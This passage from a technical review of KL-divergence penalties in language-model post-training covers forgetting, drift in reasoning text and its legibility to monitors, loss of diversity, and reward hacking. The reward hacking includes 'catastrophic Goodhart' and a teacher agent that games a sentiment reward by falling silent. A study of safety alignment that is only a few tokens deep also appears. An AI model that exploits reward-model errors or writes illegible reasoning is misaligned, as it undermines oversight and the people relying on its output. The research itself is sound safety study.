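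*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across its models, tasks and methods, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variance. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the starting model generated, and "Llama answers" means SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

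| Training task | Method | Forward KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | Llama answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Number puzzles | Own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Number puzzles | Llama answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Number puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO on puzzles moved the model more than ten times as far in KL as SFT on the model's own answers to knowledge questions, yet it caused much less forgetting. KL may still be a useful warning of forgetting within a single task, but these figures don't support using one threshold across tasks.

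The result for SFT on the model's own answers is surprising because, in theory, a model's correct answers are samples from the closest policy that is always correct, so training on them should do little harm. In further tests, SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each epoch.

Chen and colleagues also tested the penalty by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Across their experiments, sampling from the current policy protected old skills much more than the penalty did. Such sampling isn't always enough, because InstructGPT's PPO runs also used it and still lost some skills. Developers therefore need to test the skills they want to keep. If some have declined, they can add pretraining text to the training data or try averaging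 the model's weights with those of the initial model.

### Drift in reasoning text

Many developers train reasoning models without a KL penalty and reward only the final answer, but people may need to read the reasoning to check what a model is doing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far this text can move from human language. They define language drift as

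drift(π) = average over prompts of KL( human ‖ π )

where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. This is a forward KL, so it is large when the policy rarely writes what people would. Nobody can calculate it, because the human distribution is unknown, but it is still possible to prove things about it.

The first theorem is that drift is unlimited when only correct answers are rewarded, because a policy can make human-like reasoning arbitrarily rare without losing reward as long as its answers stay correct. The second is that drift under SFT has a finite limit, because the policy must keep assigning some probability to everything in the training distribution. That limit can still be very large. If the starting loss is 100 nats and a text appears once in a million examples, the loss alone guarantees only that the text's log probability stays above −100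 million.

The first theorem doesn't include a KL penalty. With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula for the optimal policy never reduces a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At the optimum, therefore,

drift(π*) ≤ drift(ρ) + 1/β

The optimal policy can be at most 10 nats further from human language than the reference is when β = 0.1, and at most 100 nats further when β = 0.01. A real run can exceed these limits if it doesn't reach the optimum.

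#### How much reward a limit on drift costs

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. For every cap, there is a looser one that allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the most capable models with this kind of training.

The proof assumes that people give every possible response, including wrong answers, some probability. A policy that is always right gives wrong answers zero probability, so its forward KL is infinite even if its reasoning reads exactly like a person's. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. They reply that if a policy followed typical human reasoning with a right answer on a problem people usually get wrong, the words in that reasoning would have changed meaning.

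But a policy has another option, which is to write the correct solutions that people would write only rarely. Suppose it keeps the human proportions among correct solutions and among wrong ones, and changes only how often it is right. Its drift is then at most

log( 1 / error rate )

That is 4.6 nats at 99% accuracy and 13.8 nats at 99.9999%, however hard the problem is. Every solution would still be one that a person might write, so the theorem allows for a very small loss of legibility. Training may not find such a policy, though, and Sullivan and Koller say they don't know how steep the tradeoff is in practice. They haven't tested the third theorem experimentally, but they point out that when DeepSeek penalized language mixing, its model's reasoning became more readable and the model performed worse.

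#### Experiments on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover new behavior. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using either SFT on written solutions or the *DAPO* recipe, with five seeds each. To measure legibility, they gave three other small language models parts of a trained model's reasoning, but not the question, and had them predict the trained model's final answer. A negative difference below means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

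| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, but it often lost credit because it went on to invent and answer another question. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The difference remained between checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble following reasoning from runs with other seeds after reinforcement learning than after SFT, which suggests that each run changed the model's reasoning in a different way.

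The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only three models, which differ in more than their familiarity with the task. The readers were language models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so a person might have followed the reasoning more easily. SFT may have had an advantage because it taught the models to imitate clearly written solutions. Since the *DAPO* recipe has no KL penalty, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning legible or how much it would have reduced accuracy.

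## Effects on diversity

A model can write fluent, accurate text and still give nearly the same answer every time. This is a problem for anyone who wants several story ideas, or who samples many attempts at a hard problem in the hope that one succeeds. Models trained with the KL penalty still lose much of their variety, even though part of the penalty is an entropy bonus, which should help preserve it.

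### How researchers measure diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) measures diversity within a prompt by comparing 16 responses to it, and diversity across prompts by comparing single responses to 500 different prompts. For example, a model that always tells one joke when asked about cats and a different one when asked about dogs has no diversity within a prompt but some across prompts.

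The wording score counted distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. The content score measured how much the responses differed after a network turned each one into a vector. The logic score used a classifier to check how often sentences from different responses contradicted or implied one another. Random words would do very well on the wording score, so these scores mean little without a measure of quality.

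Diversity of opinion needs separate tests, since two responses can share almost no words and still take the same side. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) test which side a model takes when the prompt doesn't ask for one, and whether it can take a particular side on request (steerability). For mathematics and code, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k falls when all k attempts at a problem use the same wrong approach.

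### What the optimal policy preserves

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that because the reverse KL includes an entropy bonus, the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of good response. The proof shows that if the reference gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too. But that probability can be so small that the response never appears in practice.

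Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 90% and a rare one 10%. If both have the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1 at every β. If β is 0.01 and the common response's reward is higher by 0.1, the odds in its favor are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the rare response's probability falls to 0.0005%. If the rare response's reward is higher by 0.1 instead, its probability rises to 99.96%. At this β, both responses keep a probability of at least 10% only if the rare one's reward is 0 to 0.044 higher than the common one's.

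GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself leads to collapse. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the lower-reward one by more than 10⁴³. When a program checks the answers, all correct ones earn the same reward, so the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for them, which can be very uneven. More computation or better exploration wouldn't help, because the optimal policy itself is narrow.

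With equal rewards, though, this explains only why training doesn't add variety, because a policy that keeps the 9-to-1 ratio is as varied among correct answers as the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues found an actual loss of variety when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most produced only 1, which the starting model already favored. Any run that produced only 2 can't have reached the optimum, because the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio.

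The penalty does little to prevent this kind of drift. In the 9-to-1 example, dropping the rare response adds only 0.105 nats of KL, which at β = 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.001. Sampling noise during training can easily outweigh that.

### Majorities and preference collapse

The same exponential exaggerates majority opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of two responses that the reference model produces equally often, one of which 80% of people prefer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power and produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. If only 60% of people preferred that response, the policy would still produce it 98% of the time by the same formula.

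Exaggerating the majority's preference does harm when people disagree because their values or tastes differ, since it suppresses the minority's views. If they disagree because of random error, it removes noise, as taking a vote would. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies a distortion that remains even with a perfect reward model and β = 1. The paper's goal is for a model's odds to match people's preferences, but the optimal policy multiplies the preference odds by the reference model's odds. In the 9-to-1 example, if 70% of people preferred the rare response, the policy would still give the common one 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for cases where the reference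 is so lopsided that the policy almost completely ignores a minority preference.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the reference model often assigned one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. That explanation also raises a doubt about their standard, because a model can express two viewpoints equally often and still give very different probabilities to two particular wordings of them. In the Bayesian account of the penalty, the reference's odds are a legitimate prior, whereas Xiao and colleagues treat them as bias.

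Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL term counteracts. The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. The optimal policy would be even narrower without the penalty, but at its usual strength the penalty still leaves the policy far from representing people proportionally.

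### Kirk and colleagues' experiments

Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with β = 0.05. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of wording and content within a prompt, and slightly reduced diversity across prompts. They also tested OPT, an older family of open models. The scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, were as follows, where higher means more diverse:

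| Measure | Within a prompt, SFT | Within a prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Content | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, this model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. The smallest OPT model's summaries of different posts also became more alike, and its score for content diversity across posts fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Best-of-64 sampling with the same kind of reward model left that score at 0.72, so selecting for reward doesn't by itself make responses to different prompts more alike.

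When Kirk and colleagues varied β with the LLaMA model, larger values led to less diverse summaries for a given prompt, and generally to worse ones. A larger β should instead restore some of the lost diversity, since it moves the optimal policy toward the SFT model. The formula for the optimal policy can't explain this result, so the cause probably lies in the training process, but they didn't identify it.

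### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Dierking and colleagues trained models on questions about everyday decisions with two possible answers, always favoring the answer that fit one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. With only two answers, they could calculate the average reward and the KL exactly in their RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 instead of estimating them from samples, which made the results much less noisy. As theory predicts, models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer toward the opposite side after the same number of steps. DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern.

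The models also defaulted to the trained side on topics that training hadn't covered and when they answered in their own words. When steering failed, they usually couldn't tell which answer matched the requested view. Fine-tuning them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of their steerability. A deployed assistant might lose less steerability because its training combines many goals, whereas the training signal here was deliberately one-sided.

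West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared pretrained Llama 3.1 models with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7. When asked for ten numbers in a row, they spread their choices more evenly but tended to avoid repeats, whereas truly random sequences of that length most often contain three repeats.

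The models also played games against an opponent that could see the probability of each possible move. The scores below are the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu 3 is an open training recipe with three stages.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Pretrained | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
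| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, just over half of Tulu 3's decline in variety came from SFT, and the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. A KL penalty toward the SFT model can't restore variety that SFT has already removed.

Training data also affects diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 models from the Olmo 3 family across 15 tasks. Two branches of the family went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data, and their diversity changed in different ways. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty itself.

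Human preferences can themselves reduce variety. West and Potts asked people to compare short poems on four topics. The pretrained model wrote the most original poem every time but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Even an accurate reward model would therefore probably steer a policy away from original poems.

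### Changing the divergence or its weights

Some remedies change the optimal policy. The table shows the probability that the optimal policy under each of four objectives gives the rare response in the 90/10 example at β = 0.01. The column for separate weights uses an entropy weight of 0.1. For MARA, a method that adjusts the rewards, both responses are counted as good.

| Difference in reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Separate weights | MARA |
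|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common response higher by 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 23% | 50% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Rare response higher by 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 69% | 50% |

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy for a forward KL penalty:

π(y) = β·ρ(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the 9-to-1 ratio unchanged. When rewards differ, the lower-scoring response loses probability less drastically than with the reverse KL, because the formula contains no exponential. But it can still become rare, and in their experiments a forward KL penalty alone did not prevent collapse. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference's bias also remains under any f-divergence, a family that includes both KLs and the chi-squared divergence.

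A forward KL can also measure distance from a target policy instead of the reference. Unlike the reverse KL, it becomes infinite if the policy stops producing a response that the target includes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimizes the reverse KL. They define a target that removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation to the forward KL for training. A policy that can't match its target exactly may put some probability on wrong answers to cover all the right ones, which would lower its reward.

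Both methods are for reasoning tasks, not RLHF. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also addresses reasoning tasks, and proposes alternative f-divergences for models whose pass@k falls as their single-attempt accuracy rises. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reverse KL but reshapes the reference distribution, and reports gains in both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics.

Slocum and colleagues separate the entropy bonus from the rest of the reverse KL and give it its own weight, α. The optimal policy becomes

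π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

which is the usual one when α = β. A larger α flattens the distribution over whole responses, including bad ones. If α is ten times β, a nonsense response that the reference considers a billion times less likely than a good one becomes only about eight times less likely, unless the reward model also marks it down.

They tested a DPO version of this objective on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In chat, it gave a better tradeoff between diversity and quality than raising the sampling temperature of an ordinary DPO model, though quality still fell at high values of α. It beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school math problems with 128 attempts. Ordinary DPO remained better on easy and medium problems, where one good approach is usually enough.

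Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a pure entropy bonus in PPO-based RLHF. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model's tokens are, was 2,344 for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Their revised method keeps the KL penalty for responses that are improbable under the reference model and uses the entropy bonus for the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 41% for OPT and 29% for Llama 2.

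### Changing the reward

MARA, from GX-Chen and colleagues, selects an anchor, z, the response most probable under the reference among those that score above a threshold. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β·log( ρ(z)/ρ(y) )

MARA's added term exactly cancels the effect of the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor, so all good responses have the same optimal probability. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

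The method was also tested on chat, using a learned reward model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. RLOO is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column counts distinct kinds of answer.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from another model | Content diversity | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
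| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA lowered training reward by only 0.14 to 0.23 points and scored higher with the other reward model, but it did not restore the content diversity that training had removed. Given standard errors of about 0.25 in the last column, only the forward KL version clearly produced more kinds of answers than RLOO.

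A developer can also reward diversity explicitly. In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer sets a target proportion for each viewpoint, a language model classifies the viewpoint each response expresses, and PPO-style training rewards the policy for matching the targets. In their RLHF experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural value while bringing the model's default opinions on another closer to the target. The loss in reward depends on how differently the reward model scores the viewpoints. If one of two viewpoints scores a point higher, a policy that expresses both equally often averages half a point less than a policy that always expresses the higher-scoring one.

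## What a KL number fails to show about humanlike behavior

A small KL from a reference trained on human text does not show that a policy behaves much as people do, although people often infer this. The policy can drop a minority of the reference's responses with a KL of only a fraction of a nat, which can visibly change its behavior. The reference may also model people inaccurately, or fine-tuning may have moved it away from human behavior. The penalty measures KL in only one direction and averages over prompts and tokens. In long interactions, small changes can add up to a very different outcome.

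### Two opposite cases

Suppose the reference recommends a dangerous dose of a drug in one response per million, and training raises this to one in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

A service that handles a million conversations a day would go from one such response a day to 10,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty would reduce the average reward by 0.008.

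Now suppose training changes only the opening phrase. The reference begins one response in 10,000 with "Happy to help with that", and the policy begins every response that way. The KL is log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, which is more than 100 times the KL in the first case, though few users would mind the change.

A KL limit does put a ceiling on how common a behavior can become. The table shows the highest share of responses that a behavior can reach, depending on how rare it is under the reference:

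| KL from the reference (nats) | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

A policy whose KL from the reference is only 1 nat can produce a behavior up to 9.5% of the time even if the reference produces it once in a million samples. If the reference produces it once in a billion samples, the limit is still 5.9%.

### When rare responses earn huge rewards

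Whether training moves toward a rare behavior depends on the behavior's reward. Kwa and colleagues study the extreme case, in which a few very rare responses have enormous proxy rewards. They treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their proof constructs a policy directly. Choose a threshold t, and give the responses that score above t a total probability of c/t, without changing their relative proportions. Each of them earns more than t, so together they add at least c to the average reward. If q is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the KL is at most about

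(c/t) · log( c/(t·q) )

As t rises, c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero while the gain stays at c or more. The following table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = exp(−t):

| Threshold t | Policy's share of responses above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
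|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL from the reference model can't gain much utility, so nearly all of the extra reward must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

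They also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, lowering β raises the utility of the optimal policy without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose utility follows a standard Gaussian, and the reward model's error averages zero with a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average, and is zero for all others. The highest scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to where it started.

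The real reward models that the researchers tested looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for a chat model's text were roughly normally distributed, and so were a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. They think the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed more likely comes from errors that depend on the quality of the response than from heavy-tailed errors.

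Even with heavy tails, training might never find these policies. The theorem shows only that they exist, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they expect that reward and KL would more likely both grow with a fixed β. They worry more about runs with a cap or target for KL, where a policy could keep raising its score by making its hacks more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

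Bounding the reward prevents this problem, but it can distort the goal when real outcomes include extremes, as trading profits do. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The paper proves that a fixed divergence budget then limits how much the reward can grow, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

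### Errors in the reference

Pretraining makes the forward KL from human text to the reference small, and the RLHF penalty keeps the reverse KL from the policy to the reference small. Keeping both small doesn't limit how far the policy can be from people. Suppose the reference does something 1% of the time that people never do, but otherwise matches them. The forward KL from people to the reference is only 0.01 nats. If the policy is identical to the reference, its KL to the reference is zero, but its KL to people is infinite.

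Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the gap between a small KL and humanlike behavior matters most in unfamiliar situations. They analyze an ideal Bayesian predictor that has learned from human actions. After an unprecedented event, the predictor gives meaningful probability to people switching to some simple new behavior, because its data can't rule this out. A policy can wait for such an event and then pursue nearly maximal reward. The KL this requires is limited by the length of a short program that describes the event, the reward and the level of reward sought. More human data helps extremely slowly, because it only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find.

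Nobody can build this ideal predictor, so the researchers tested a related effect with Mixtral, a pretrained model. Their agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent's reward was how positive a classifier judged each student reply to be. The agent's design guaranteed that its KL from Mixtral over the whole conversation stayed within 10 or 20 nats.

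With 20 nats of KL, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

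A KL divergence of ten nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people write. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward.

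One proposal is to use a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of people would give it. If one of those models is correct, the policy's KL from this reference is never lower than its KL from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The reference's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system would have to ask a person for help the rest of the time. No one has a practical way to compute such a reference yet.

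### A reference that has already moved

Most developers measure KL from a fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any distance from human behavior that fine-tuning has already added. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured that distance by comparing how much probability pretrained models and their post-trained versions gave to people's responses in psychology experiments. The data covered 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses.

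Post-trained models predicted people worse than their pretrained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained versions improved at predicting people. Less random output doesn't fully explain the difference, because the post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's less often.

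These comparisons cover the whole of post-training and don't isolate SFT. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model less humanlike. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

Writing style shows a similar pattern. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a pretrained version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic variation in English texts written by people. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025), Xu and Zubiaga found that PPO made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect as machine-written, despite a KL penalty toward the SFT model. For one of their two tasks, the SFT model had been trained on responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so the KL measured distance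 from a model trained to imitate another language model.

### What people write and what they prefer

Even a perfect reference wouldn't keep an optimized policy humanlike. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start from the formula for the optimal policy and suppose that the reference reproduces human responses exactly. Unless people like all of those responses equally, reweighting them by reward moves the policy away from what people write. Training could instead correct an imperfect reference, but only if the reward for each response equaled

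β · log( human probability / reference probability )

plus a constant for each prompt. Preferences aren't designed to have this form. In three preference datasets, the researchers found at most a weak tendency for people to prefer the more humanlike response. The tendency disappeared or reversed when they compared responses of similar length.

They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on answers that people had written and voted on. Compared with weighting all answers equally, giving more weight to popular answers lowered the probability the models assigned to unseen human answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers or assigning the same weights at random also lowered it, so the drop comes from uneven weighting itself. DPO also lowered this probability when it started from a model already fitted to the human answers.

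The RLHF penalty can miss such a loss, because the reverse KL stays fairly small when a policy drops answers that the reference often gives. A forward KL from human text, like Sullivan and Koller's measure of language drift, would reveal the loss, but nobody can calculate it. The unknown human probabilities do cancel out, however, when comparing two models:

KL(human‖π) − KL(human‖ρ) = average over human responses of log( ρ(y|x) / π(y|x) )

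Researchers can estimate how much further the policy is from human behavior than the reference is by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to a set of human responses.

### How KL is spread over prompts and tokens

An average KL can hide a large change on a few prompts. If a policy is 50 nats from the reference on 1% of prompts and 0.1 nats away on the rest, its average KL is 0.6 nats.

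The same can happen within a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the chat models' predictions were much closer to those of the pretrained models once a harmful answer was under way. The answers came from another model, so these figures differ from the KL in an RLHF penalty, which is computed on the policy's own samples.

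KL doesn't always concentrate this way. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with a different method and reports that their KL from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts.

In reasoning models, a few scattered tokens can account for most of the difference that training makes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained on verifiable rewards. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions in the DAPO-trained version, and at more than 98% in SimpleRL, which was trained more conservatively.

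The researchers then let one model write a response and swapped in the other's choice of token where the two diverged. The accuracies are for the 2024 AIME competition:

| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Pretrained | *DAPO* | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
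| SimpleRL | Pretrained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| *DAPO* | Pretrained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Most of the tokens swapped in from the pretrained model looked reasonable, and a reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. Accuracy can therefore differ threefold or fivefold even when the KL per token is low.

### Small changes over many steps

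When an agent takes many actions, small differences from the reference in each one can add up to a large difference overall. Suppose the reference takes a risky shortcut in 0.1% of steps and the policy in 1%. The KL is only 0.014 nats per step, but over 200 steps the chance of at least one shortcut rises from 18% to 87%. The KL for the whole task is 2.8 nats, which is more informative than the per-step average. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL per token, yet silent replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

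*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes measuring the situations a policy reaches. Its occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting less. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

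They estimate the divergence between occupancy measures by training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The table shows median true rewards with the best coefficient for each penalty, where higher is better:

| Penalty | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
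| KL on action probabilities | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in all three simulations, but in the first two it gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. Penalizing occupancy did better in all three.

The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the response is the only action. The RLHF experiment therefore tests only the choice of divergence. The true reward, as scored by a larger reward model, was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27).

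The chi-squared divergence comes with a guarantee. With rewards measured in standard deviations, and r for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) )

For the rare drug advice, χ² is about 100. If r is 0.8, the proxy reward must rise by more than 6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. For the harmless opening phrase, χ² is about 10,000 and the threshold is 60 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence penalizes both changes more heavily than KL does, but it is still about 100 times larger for the harmless one.

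### KL beside other measures of human likeness

Some studies calculate a divergence directly between model text and human text, then compare it with another measure. *MAUVE* (2021) introduces a score for comparing collections of the two. The score reflects two kinds of error: model text that people would be unlikely to write, and human text that the model fails to produce. It is based on the KL of each collection from a series of mixtures of both, and using mixtures keeps the values finite.

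*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) compares the MAUVE score with related measures on web text. Another KL-based measure correlated at 0.93 with people's ratings of how humanlike the text was. The standard MAUVE score and the other measures, including some based on the chi-squared divergence, all reached 0.85. These results support using divergences from human text, but they don't show that KL from a reference model would track people's ratings as well.

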